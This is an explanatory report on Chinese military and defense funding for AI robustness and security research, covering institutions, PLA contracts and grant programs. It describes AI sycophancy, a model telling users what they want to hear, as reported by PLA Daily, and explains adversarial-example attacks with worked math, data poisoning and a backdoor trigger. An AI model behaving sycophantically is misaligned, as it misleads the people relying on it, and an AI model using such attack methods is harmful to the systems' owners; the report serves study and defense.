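# Chinese defense and national-security funding for AI robustness and security research

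## What is defense-funded AI security research, and who does it in China?

Defense-funded AI security research is the study of how to attack, protect and control artificial intelligence (AI) systems, carried out or paid for by a country's armed forces, defense industry or security services. In China it ranges from mathematical papers on why image-recognition software makes strange mistakes to contracts for software that steers drones. Some of the researchers work in military academies, others in ordinary universities and companies. They publish some of their work in English. Because classified work is not public, outsiders cannot tell what share of the research is published.

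*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), one of the open papers, reviews 69 papers on fooling cameras with real objects, such as printed patches and painted vehicles. All five authors list an affiliation with the Defense Innovation Institute of the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The first author also lists Zhejiang University, a civilian university in Hangzhou, and another author also lists the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which the PLA runs. The introduction discusses facial payment, medical images and self-driving cars, and a military setting comes up in the discussion of hiding things from surveillance drones.

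Although the paper lists a military affiliation, its acknowledgments list no defense program, only two grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian funder. The PLA presumably pays the salaries of the researchers it employs, but that is an inference from their affiliation.

### Fooling a model by arithmetic

Robustness means how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when someone has chosen them to make it fail. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) count both deliberate attacks and accidents under the term. A camera that fails in fog has a robustness problem, and so does a camera that misreads a stop sign because somebody put stickers on it.

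The sign with stickers is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. When the alteration is a real object, pattern or signal that a sensor picks up, such as the stickers, researchers call this a physical adversarial attack. Many adversarial examples exist only as changed numbers in an image file, which makes them easier to produce and study.

Finding one is an optimization problem. Call the model f, the input x and the correct answer y. The loss, L, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse; developers train a model by pushing it down. The attacker pushes it up, by looking for a small change d to the input:

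maximize L(f(x + d), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change and e is the attacker's budget. A common measure for images is the largest change to any single pixel, so e caps how much each pixel may change. Wang and colleagues write the problem a little differently, as a search for the smallest change within the budget that flips the answer, but the idea is the same.

A toy classifier computes a score, 2x₁ − 3x₂, from two features of an object. It labels the object "vehicle" if the score is positive and "background" if it is negative. A real vehicle with features (0.6, 0.3) scores 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.1 lowers the score by reducing the first feature to 0.5, because its weight is positive, and raising the second to 0.4, because its weight is negative. The new score is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2,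 so the classifier labels the vehicle "background".

No other change within the budget lowers the score more. The score fell by 0.5, which is the budget multiplied by the sum of the sizes of the two weights, 0.1 × (2 + 3). With the standard logistic loss, which for a true vehicle is log(1 + exp(−score)), the loss rose from about 0.55 to about 0.80. The harm comes from the direction of the change, since raising both features by the same 0.1 gives a score of 0.2, and the classifier still outputs "vehicle".

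Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this reasoning into a recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

d = e · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient, ∇ₓL, shows whether raising each feature would raise the loss, and the attacker changes each feature by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises it. On the toy classifier, this method gives exactly the answer above, (−0.1, +0.1). On a deep neural network it gives only an approximation, though often a good one because, according to the paper, such networks behave almost linearly.

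Attacking only two features has little effect, but the effect grows with the number of features. If a linear model has 1,000 features, with weights of the same average size as in the toy case, a step of only 0.002 on each feature moves the score by 5. An image has many thousands of pixels, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The change was visible, at a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read such digits. A much smaller change to a photograph, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, was enough to make GoogLeNet, a well-known network, misclassify it.

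All this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which normally takes a copy of the model, and an opponent's model is seldom available. The attacker can instead build the attack on their own model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the opponent's. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks transferred between two digit-reading networks, but less than half the time. One network was ordinary and the other had been trained on adversarial examples. Attacks built on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and attacks built on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time.

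An attacker can also act earlier, while the model is being trained. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to teach the model something wrong. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a chosen trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a small square of white pixels. Whenever the square appears in an image, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Without the square, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor.

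Existing defenses are weaker than a newcomer might expect. The best-known is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples labeled with the right answers. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut one network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST lists it among the most promising methods but notes that it tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST also says that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken published defenses. Most defenses rely on trial and error and lack the kind of proof that cryptographers often have.

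This makes it hard to sort papers into attack and defense. Wang and colleagues justify their survey by calling the study of attacks a precondition for robust systems. That is fair, since there is little reason to trust a defense until somebody has tried hard to break it. But a method for testing one's own camera can also be used to blind someone else's, and the text of a paper rarely shows which use its funder has in mind.

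### Security, control and alignment

The research described so far all involves an opponent. Protecting an AI system from attack means asking what an enemy could do to it, such as painting a pattern on a truck so that a drone's camera fails to detect it, or slipping bad images into the drone's training data.

Even with no enemy nearby, the same drone may leave its assigned area or continue a mission after its operator has called it back. Engineers who work on controllable autonomy try to prevent such failures by keeping machine decision-making within set limits and ensuring that people can predict, interrupt and override it.

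Frontier alignment research asks how to make the most capable general AI models, those behind chatbots and software agents, pursue intended goals and remain under human oversight. It uses some tools from robustness research, but its central difficulty is different. In the formula above, the correct answer y is given. Everyone agrees, for example, that the classifier should label a vehicle as a vehicle. With a general model, the hard part is often specifying what it should aim at and then finding out whether it is aiming at that, and robustness to manipulated inputs would not solve this problem. Toner and Acharya accordingly put reward learning, in which a model has to learn what its objective should be, in a separate category from robustness.

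Chinese researchers also study frontier AI risks, an interest that began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* lists papers by Chinese researchers on the risk that AI agents copy themselves and on defenses against malicious fine-tuning, which means retraining a finished model for harmful purposes. There is also a policy network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet.

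The Chinese word *anquan* blurs these distinctions because it covers both safety (preventing accidents) and security (preventing deliberate abuse or sabotage). TC260 used "security" in its own English title for the Chinese standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), and the American translators changed it to "safety".

### The institutions

The organizations' names do not reliably indicate who controls them. The National University of Defense Technology belongs to the PLA, for example, but the "Seven Sons of National Defense" do not.

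| Body | What it is | Relation to the PLA |
|---|---|---|
| Central Military Commission (CMC) | The Party and state body at the top of the armed forces. Its Science and Technology Commission guides defense research; its Equipment Development Department handles weapons procurement. | Commands it |
| PLA research bodies | The Academy of Military Sciences, NUDT and others | Part of it |
| SASTIND | The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, a civilian agency that oversees the defense industry and funds some defense research | Outside it |
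| Seven Sons | Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, and two universities in Nanjing, one for aeronautics and astronautics and one for science and technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them. | Outside it, with close ties |
| Civilian universities | Universities under the education ministry, a local government or another non-security body, such as Tsinghua and Zhejiang | Outside it; ties vary |
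| Defense companies | State-owned groups such as CETC (electronics), CASC (missiles and space) and NORINCO (arms) | Suppliers |
| State-security and police ministries | The Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, with their own institutes and universities | Outside it |

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, keeps a database of these bodies. In September 2025, ASPI counted nearly 100 civilian universities in it, along with 50 PLA institutions, 12 state-owned defense conglomerates, three Ministry of State Security institutions and four Ministry of Public Security universities. ASPI selects institutions with defense or security links, so the database doesn't represent Chinese higher education as a whole. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, also helps shape civilian AI rules. Its Third Research Institute helped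 draft the TC260 standard, along with Zhejiang University, Beihang and many companies.

*The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a new institute for defense science and technology innovation at the Academy of Military Sciences, with one center for AI and another for unmanned systems. The institute has been recruiting civilians. It is probably the "Defense Innovation Institute" listed on the survey of vision attacks, though this identification is based on the similar names.

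Military-civil fusion is the policy of linking civilian and defense research, industry and procurement so that they support one another. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods, a policy called civil-military integration. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007. Xi Jinping then made the policy a national strategy with wider aims, including giving the PLA access to civilian technology and letting more civilian firms compete for PLA contracts. In 2017 he became chair of a new central commission for military-civil fusion, and the Party wrote the policy into its constitution. A strategy outline followed in 2018, but the government has never published it in full. It is unclear how well the policy has worked. Kania found more progress in emerging industries than in traditional weapons-making, and warned that investment funds may not spend the sums they announce.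 The term has become less common in public. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou could not say why, but they think the goals remain the same.

### Four kinds of link

Chinese AI researchers can be linked to the military in at least four different ways: being part of the PLA, holding a defense grant, winning a PLA contract, or working at a university with defense ties. Because these links look similar, it is easy to conclude wrongly that China's policy of military-civil fusion means every Chinese AI researcher works for the army.

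Being part of the PLA is the clearest of them. Researchers at AMS or NUDT work for a military institution, which their papers usually name in the address line. Readers cannot tell from the address who paid for a given project, as the survey with its two civilian grants illustrates.

A defense grant is funding for a project from a military or defense-industry program. The person who carries out the project may be a professor at a civilian university who has never served in the military. The evidence is normally the grant acknowledgment, the note in a paper that names its funders, often with grant numbers. Unlike an author's address, it links money to a particular piece of research. But authors write the acknowledgment themselves, and readers have little means of checking what they left out.

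The PLA awards contracts by publishing a notice, taking bids and paying the winner to deliver software, a prototype or a study. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The Seven Sons won 114 of these contracts, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven. The sums were mostly modest. Where the notice gave a value, contracts won by universities and research institutes averaged about $161,000. The notices cover all kinds of AI, including drones and translation software, so the counts are a poor measure of security research. A few contracts have titles that are closer to the subject. For example, Beijing Jiaotong University, a civilian institution, won a contract for a module to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). McFaul and colleagues infer from the title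 that the module is likely a tool for testing robustness.

NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* (2025) reported that the PLA had barred three of the Seven Sons from its procurement in November 2025 over alleged bid-rigging. The story relies on notices reviewed by *The Epoch Times*, NTD's sister paper and a harsh critic of Beijing, so it deserves some caution. If the report is right, it shows that even these universities are far from being military units, since an army doesn't ban its own units from bidding.

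Of the four links, a job at a university with defense ties is the weakest, and probably the one outsiders most often mistake for the others. The university's ties can still be substantial. ASPI's *The China Defence Universities Tracker*, the 2019 report that accompanied the database, identified 101 agreements since 1999 under which SASTIND or its predecessor helped build up 61 universities, including Tsinghua and Peking University. By late 2017, more than 150 universities held credentials that let them take part in classified weapons projects. ASPI considers the Seven Sons so integrated into the defense system that they are better described as defense universities than as civilian ones.

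But these facts describe institutions with thousands of staff. Even at the Seven Sons, only about half of research spending went to defense, by the same report's estimate, so a Beihang address on a paper about adversarial examples doesn't show whether defense money funded it. The survey's first author lists addresses at both Zhejiang University and the Academy of Military Sciences, and only the second shows a link to the army.

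## Why does the Chinese military want AI that withstands attack, and what does it buy?

Chinese officers and defense engineers have written a good deal about how AI could fail in a war. They worry that an enemy will deceive their sensors or corrupt their data, and that nobody will understand why a model gave a particular answer. They also worry that commanders will trust the machine when they shouldn't, or ignore it when it is right. The PLA's public purchasing records match these worries unevenly, with many requests for better sensors, data and networks but very few signs of tools for testing or protecting an AI model itself.

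### What military writers worry about

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviews 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to building or fielding the technology. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defense industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters appeared in journals run by the military, the defense industry or other state bodies.

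The authors were mostly writing for one another, which makes the articles more useful than official statements aimed at foreigners. But many of the authors have no access to secret projects, and those who do could not write about them. Criticizing the PLA openly can also damage a career, so Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as evidence that its author saw a weakness there. That is reasonable, though it may make the authors look more worried than they were. The search also paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so it was more likely to find people who think about nuclear crises than engineers who work on computer vision.

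Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI, and many hoped AI would let China catch up. Two authors at a Tsinghua laboratory described Chinese military AI as still in its infancy, which Bresnick considers somewhat overstated.

Some of the complaints concern sensors. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry association wrote that the country makes many kinds of sensors, but that they are well below the quality of the best foreign ones. Others described the difficulty of telling warships from civilian ships in crowded waters. An enemy can make these problems worse with camouflage and with electro-optical decoys, which look like real targets to a camera or an infrared seeker. These writers know how well deception can work, because they credit Chinese hypersonic missiles with confusing American radars and satellites in a similar way. Some would make up for poor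 quality by using more sensors, spread across several domains. That should help against a decoy that fools only one type of sensor, but it requires software that can combine the readings, which others wrote that the PLA still finds hard.

Data is another weakness. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training models. Exercises supply some, but they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and a model trained on them may behave differently in battle. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data exists only on paper. Even a real war would not fully solve the problem, because battlefield data is hard to label when the enemy is trying to deceive you. If an analyst cannot tell whether a burning vehicle in a picture was a tank or a decoy, the picture is of little use for training. Proposed remedies include simulated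 data, help from commercial firms, and transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on a related task.

A shortage of data is also a security problem. Networks trained on too little data perform poorly in new situations, and Bresnick's sources connect this weakness with "adversarial samples", also called adversarial examples. They also warn that an enemy could contaminate the training data, which is known as data poisoning. Collecting more data helps with the first problem but gives an attacker more data to tamper with.

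Adversarial examples nonetheless get less attention in this literature than one might expect. In Bresnick's table of worries about trustworthy AI, eight entries concern explainability and only two concern robustness and security. Both of the report's remarks about adversarial samples cite the same article, by Zeng Zilin, whose title concerns the American military's adoption of AI. Another article describes specialized attacks on software or hardware as the Achilles' heel of AI systems. But Bresnick gives far more space to worries about hacked networks and jammed communications than to manipulated inputs.

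One such worry is that an enemy will cut the link between a drone and its operator. Jamming can do this in the air, and underwater drones have very limited communication to begin with. Some authors conclude that unmanned vehicles should be more autonomous so that they need the link less, while others would rather improve the networks. More autonomy makes robustness more important, because a drone that acts alone depends more heavily on its model, which these authors don't yet trust.

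They distrust AI partly because it is opaque. A deep neural network computes its answer from a very large number of learned weights, and a person can't check its reasoning by reading them. Several authors call this lack of explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI, and some consider it especially risky in nuclear command and early warning. Extensive testing might partly make up for it, but nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. The PLA also lacks standards for such tests.

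### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

Some of the writers Bresnick studied fear that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, could lead to unintended escalation in a crisis. They also fear the opposite error, in which soldiers understand a system so poorly that they use it badly or not at all. Officers need some way to tell when the machine is likely to be right, because an army cannot fix both problems by simply telling them to trust AI more or to trust it less.

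On June 9, 2026, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, warned of AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" and blamed the way developers train models, including their use of human feedback. Developers adjust a chatbot according to how people rate its answers. If people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will make the model more agreeable, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

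An intelligence officer who expects an enemy landing in the north might ask a model to assess the evidence. A sycophantic model will emphasize the signs that point north and play down the rest. The officer may then take its answer as independent confirmation, although it largely repeats what the question assumed. *PLA Daily* described this kind of loop as an "information cocoon". It named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and warned of miscalculation, losses and collateral damage. This failure can happen without any enemy action, so protecting the model from hackers would not prevent it.

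*PLA Daily* usually answers worries about machines by saying that a human commander makes the final decision. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) examined a collection of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles and found that the number explicitly leaving the final decision in operations that use AI to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

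Much of that increase reflects the paper's growing coverage of AI, which rose from 967 to 2,513 articles over the same period. As a share of that total, articles affirming the commander's authority rose from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim found them by searching for keywords and nearby phrases, so the figures measure how often the paper uses certain language. Lim does not treat them as evidence of what officers privately think, but they are good evidence that the PLA has kept to its official position as its enthusiasm for AI has grown.

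Lim's main argument, published in August 2026, is that Xi Jinping is undermining this position by removing the commanders it depends on. In January the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Only two members of the commission remained, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim thinks Xi is both purging officers and pushing for AI because he does not fully trust his army's competence. The purges remove officers he distrusts, and AI might make up for their loss.

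Some senior officers want to give machines a larger role. That same month, Сизов (2026) described two new articles from the journal *China Military Science* in a Ukrainian news report, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*. In one, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decision-making in real time. In the other, researchers from the same university and NUDT wanted a more modest role for AI, in which people and machines would make decisions together and algorithms would help commanders process information and develop plans.

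The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because *PLA Daily* accepts that a commander may delegate limited decisions to a machine while keeping the power to intervene, and Zhu may have had something similar in mind. The main question is which decisions the PLA automates and whether anyone has time to stop a bad one. If software picks a response within a second, the commander may have little control beyond having switched it on. The faster the decision, the less chance a person has to notice a deceived sensor or a manipulated input, and the more the outcome depends on the model's robustness. This is perhaps the strongest military reason to want AI that withstands attack.

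### What the award notices show

Of the 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024 that McFaul and colleagues collected for CSET, 2,090 included a contract value. These totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year, so the published contracts are a tiny part of it.

Research institutions, mostly universities, won 423 of the contracts, counting only institutions that won at least two. Their contracts averaged about $161,000, compared with $747,340 for state-owned companies, and 36% gave no value. The research contracts with stated values totaled $43.4 million over two years and covered every kind of AI, from translation to drones. The PLA's spending on robustness research through this channel was some fraction of that, plus an unknown amount in contracts with no stated value.

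Nobody has published a count of the robustness contracts. McFaul and colleagues searched for notices containing terms from a long list that included "adversarial training", "malicious sample" and "explainability". They then sorted the results with a second set of keywords and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. They do not report how many notices matched each term.

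The vocabulary would make such a count difficult anyway. The Chinese term for "adversarial training" in the search list, *duikang xunlian*, can also mean an ordinary military drill in which two sides oppose each other. Another term, *anquan xitong*, can mean "safety system" or "security system", and it was on a list of terms used to mark notices as unrelated to AI. Including it was probably a sensible way to discard orders for alarms and fences, but it could also have removed a contract for an AI security system, unless the language model classified the contract as relevant and a person then restored it.

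Three of the university contracts that McFaul and colleagues mention come closest to robustness or control. Their report gives the winner and title of each, but not the price or the buying unit. The buyer was the PLA in most of the notices and a state-owned defense company in some.

Beijing Jiaotong University's contract was for an "uncertainty analysis module" for deep reinforcement learning, together with a "verification environment". Reinforcement learning programs usually train in a simulator and can fail badly in situations the simulator never produced. Uncertainty analysis is meant to detect such situations.

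A common method is to train several copies of the program from different random starting points and compare their answers. Suppose five copies estimate how good it would be to turn left. In a familiar situation, their estimates are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and the machine can safely use the average of 0.80. In an unfamiliar one, the estimates are −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The copies disagree too widely for their average of 0.4 to mean much, so the machine should slow down or call its operator.

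This works better against chance errors than against deliberate attacks. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker may find an input that pushes all five copies toward the same wrong answer, and the machine will then appear confident. The Beijing Jiaotong title still most naturally refers to a tool for testing robustness, but it doesn't indicate which method the university used, what machine the module was for, or whether the buyer was considering attacks at all.

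Tsinghua University won a contract for what McFaul and colleagues translate as "AI Adversarial Virtual Target Generation Software for UAVs" (drones). Part of the original name is blanked out with "XX". McFaul and colleagues suggest that the software may help to stress-test drones' targeting systems. The name is ambiguous, though, because the word they translate as "adversarial" is again *duikang*, which computer scientists use for adversarial examples and soldiers use for a confrontation between opposing sides. The software might generate fake targets designed to fool a recognition model, or it might generate virtual opponents for drones to practice against. If it makes fake targets, the buyer could use them to find weaknesses in its own drones or to work out how to deceive someone else's.

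Shanghai Jiao Tong University's contract, listed in a November 2023 notice, was for research on a "bidirectional control method" for a neural network's decision-making module. This is the hardest of the three to interpret. Control might pass back and forth between a person and the network, which would make the project relevant to human oversight, or it might equally pass between the network and another piece of software. McFaul and colleagues offer no interpretation. The title shows little beyond the fact that someone in the Chinese defense system wanted research on controlling a neural decision module.

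A fourth contract, which went to a drone maker owned by the missile and space group CASC, relates to the complaints about testing. It covered a set of measures and a model for verifying the performance of a detection sensor on the Rainbow-4 drone. The purpose is clearer here, since the buyer evidently wanted to know how well the sensor works, but nothing in the title suggests that anyone would try to fool it.

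### What the PLA asked for

Award notices contain little beyond a title and a winner. Requests for proposals, in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids, are more detailed. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) analyzed more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

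Many of the requests had small budgets and allowed only three to six months for the work. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and had modest expectations for each project. Six months can be enough to build a prototype or adapt a commercial product, but it is very little time for research on defending neural networks. The PLA also barred some newcomers by requiring bidders on many requests to have at least three years of operating experience.

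The PLA's requests included software for recognizing submarines by sound, tools for making deepfakes, and a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once. But the report by Probasco and colleagues describes no request to test a model against adversarial examples, check training data for poisoning, search a trained model for backdoors, or protect a model from tampering.

A few of the PLA's requests come close to asking for AI that withstands attack. One was for AI tools to detect "cyber backdoors", but these are hidden ways into a computer system, a matter for ordinary cybersecurity, rather than backdoors that an attacker trains into a model. Another was for AI to stress-test encryption, which would test the encryption rather than the AI. The PLA also wanted algorithms to counteract jamming, which protect the signal a system depends on but not the model that interprets it. Finally,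 it asked for four models to detect deepfakes, with three benchmark datasets. These defend against deception by AI, but they mainly protect people who might believe the fakes.

The closest example is face recognition. In one request the PLA asked for cameras with "anti-spoofing features", and in another for "liveness" detection, which checks that the camera is seeing a living person and not a photograph or a mask. It was therefore seeking protection against at least one kind of attack on AI, though a crude one. It also wanted systems that could recognize people wearing masks, or identify them from the side with up to 97% accuracy, which is robustness in the broad sense of coping with unusual inputs. But anti-spoofing is a common feature of commercial face-recognition products, and buying it for a security camera falls far short of a program to secure military AI.

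Here is how the worries in military writing compare with what the two CSET procurement studies describe:

| Worry | Closest purchases or requests |
|---|---|
| Weak or deceived sensors | Many requests, for example to strengthen faint signals, combine different sensors and see through camouflage |
| Too little usable data | Requests for large-scale data collection, storage and analysis |
| Jamming and hacking | Requests for anti-jamming algorithms, intrusion detection and active cyber defense |
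| Poor testing | A few, including Beijing Jiaotong's verification environment and the performance measures for the Rainbow-4's sensor |
| Attacks on the model itself | Face anti-spoofing, and possibly Tsinghua's virtual targets |
| Opaque models | None described |
| Commanders who trust AI too much or too little | Many requests for decision aids, but none described for checking how far commanders rely on them |

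The last row is a little awkward for the PLA. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA values decision aids partly because they might compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but *PLA Daily* expects those same officers to catch the machine's mistakes. The warning about sycophancy came well after the period both studies cover, so the PLA may since have started buying something to address this problem.

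The lack of such requests suggests that protecting AI models was not a prominent part of the PLA's open purchasing in those two years. Probasco and colleagues paid close attention to cyber defense and deepfakes, so they would probably have noticed a large effort to secure the models themselves.

Such requests may still have existed. Probasco and colleagues wrote about themes and did not publish a complete list. They largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles, where robustness matters a great deal, for later papers. A buyer can also include robustness as one detail in the specification for a larger system. The Beijing Jiaotong contract shows that at least one closely related purchase took place in the same two years, although the wish list describes no request like it. Other researchers cannot easily settle the matter, since the requests are no longer online and the paper does not cite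 individual documents.

Both studies rely entirely on unclassified documents. These may omit more about AI security than about other subjects, because a military that lists the weaknesses it wants to fix also shows its enemies where to attack. But the PLA was surprisingly open about other sensitive subjects, such as tracking satellites and making deepfakes, so secrecy is a possible but not obvious explanation for the missing requests.

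Neither study has evidence that the PLA adopted any of these systems. Requests and contract awards show only that someone wanted a product or chose a supplier. It is unknown whether the Beijing Jiaotong module worked or whether any unit used it. Neither study covers defense research grants, which are a more natural source of money than contracts for long-term work on attacks and defenses.

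## Which defense programs pay for the research, and how does the money reach a laboratory?

The best-documented defense grants open to AI researchers in China come from two departments of the Central Military Commission (CMC) and from SASTIND, the civilian agency that oversees the defense industry. Key laboratories and universities give out smaller sums, and some defense-industry money reaches researchers under the name of a civilian science foundation. Official calls for proposals confirm most of these channels. They include much work on computer security and battlefield sensing, but very little on protecting AI models themselves.

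Cheung (2023) told a US congressional commission in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* that China publishes no budget for defense research and leaves most of this spending out of the official defense budget, so outsiders do not know the total. The best estimate he cites is for 2011, when the 71 central agencies that disclosed their spending on science and technology accounted for 44% of the central government's total. Eight security-related bodies, including SASTIND, the defense ministry and the Ministry of State Security, disclosed nothing, so they presumably spent the other 56%, about 110 billion yuan ($17 billion). That figure is old, includes the space and nuclear agencies, and cannot be broken down to show spending on AI.

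The amounts of individual grants are easier to determine. The sums in this table come from official calls, except those for the 173 program, which come from a university's guide for its own staff. A million yuan was worth about $150,000 in both 2018 and 2022.

| Program | Chinese name | Managing body | Typical recipient | Published grant size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-strengthening ("173") technology-area fund | 173计划技术领域基金 | CMC Science and Technology Commission | Researchers under 45 | Up to 1 million yuan; 2–3 million for key projects |
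| Defense innovation special zone | 国防科技创新特区 | CMC Science and Technology Commission | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Equipment pre-research | 装备预研 | CMC Equipment Development Department (inferred) | Not stated; usually one winner per topic | 1.5–20 million yuan (open topics, 2022) |
| Basic defense research program | 国防基础科研计划 | SASTIND | Universities, institutes and companies | 0.5–5 million yuan (2018) |
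| Key-laboratory open funds | 重点实验室开放基金 | The laboratory | Outside researchers | Up to 200,000 yuan (one laboratory, 2025) |
| Joint fund with the China Academy of Engineering Physics | NSAF联合基金 | The academy and the National Natural Science Foundation | University researchers | Unconfirmed |

### The Central Military Commission's programs

Cheung notes that people compare the CMC's Science and Technology Commission to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. The Commission's 173 program includes a fund for young scientists. Nanchang Hangkong University's staff guide, *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), says the fund supports new principles, concepts and methods. Projects last up to three years. An ordinary grant is worth about as much as the average PLA contract that a university or research institute won in 2023 and 2024.

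The 173 fund round in the guide had 19 research directions in an open class, 295 in class A and 89 in class B. The guide does not define classes A and B. It also covers a civil space program in which class A topics are classified and staff have to visit the research office to read them. If classes A and B of the 173 fund were restricted too, the public could see fewer than 5% of the directions. Military AI comes first in the guide's list of main areas, which also includes target detection, software and networks. Robustness research would fit under several of these headings, but the guide lists no individual topics, so it is evidence that the program exists but not that it pays for AI security research.

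The rest of the evidence comes from papers that list grant numbers containing the letters JCJQ. These letters match the initials of *jichu jiaqiang* ("foundation strengthening"), and researchers commonly take them as a sign of funding from this program.

The guide also mentions a rapid-response group that the Commission set up, which accepts proposals all year and looks for quick commercial solutions to military problems. The guide does not list the defense innovation special zone, which is a funding scheme despite its name. Outside analysts often attribute the zone to the Commission, but a claim that the zone paid for a piece of AI security research needs support from a paper's acknowledgment.

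Equipment pre-research, which appears to come under the CMC's Equipment Development Department, develops technology before a particular weapon needs it. According to the Nanchang guide, its branch for shared technologies concentrates on readiness levels 4 to 6, roughly from a component that works in the laboratory to a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Most papers on adversarial examples describe earlier-stage work.

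Two other routes in the guide suit researchers with no history of military work. The Keen Eye program (慧眼行动) looks for inventions at universities, private firms and local institutes that the military could use. It generally pays up to 2 million yuan to develop an idea further and up to 10 million to put a nearly finished technology into equipment within two years. A "quick support" scheme, which has no midterm checks, first pays 200,000 to 500,000 yuan for a risky idea, mainly from researchers under 40, and can add 1 to 2 million if the idea proves workable. Both programs publish their calls on the military's equipment-procurement website.

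The most detailed public call is *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a list of 66 open pre-research topics for shared information systems. It does not name the body in charge, so the link to the Equipment Development Department is inferred from the program's name. Each topic has an eleven-digit code, a secrecy level, a spending cap and performance targets. The caps run from 1.5 million yuan, for a device that warns soldiers of hidden threats by touch, to 20 million, for a computer processor.

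The topic closest to AI security, number 31511130302, offers 2.8 million yuan for secure multi-party computation, which lets several organizations calculate something together without showing one another their data. Suppose three headquarters want the total of their vehicle counts, 12, 30 and 8, but none will reveal its own. Each splits its count into three pieces: 12 into 5, 4 and 3; 30 into 11, 2 and 17; and 8 into 1, 9 and −2. Each keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results, 17, 15 and 18, add up to 50, the right total, and nobody has seen anyone else's count. Real systems draw the pieces at random from a huge range of numbers, so that a single piece reveals nothing.

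Training a model this way takes an enormous number of such steps, and multiplication requires extra messages between the parties, which is presumably why the topic includes speed targets. Two parties with tables of 50,000 rows and 500 columns must be able to train an XGBoost model (a common type built from decision trees) in under 1,000 seconds.

The technique keeps training data secret, which is part of protecting an AI system. It does not stop one party from contributing poisoned data, and may even help the poisoner, since the other parties cannot inspect what they receive.

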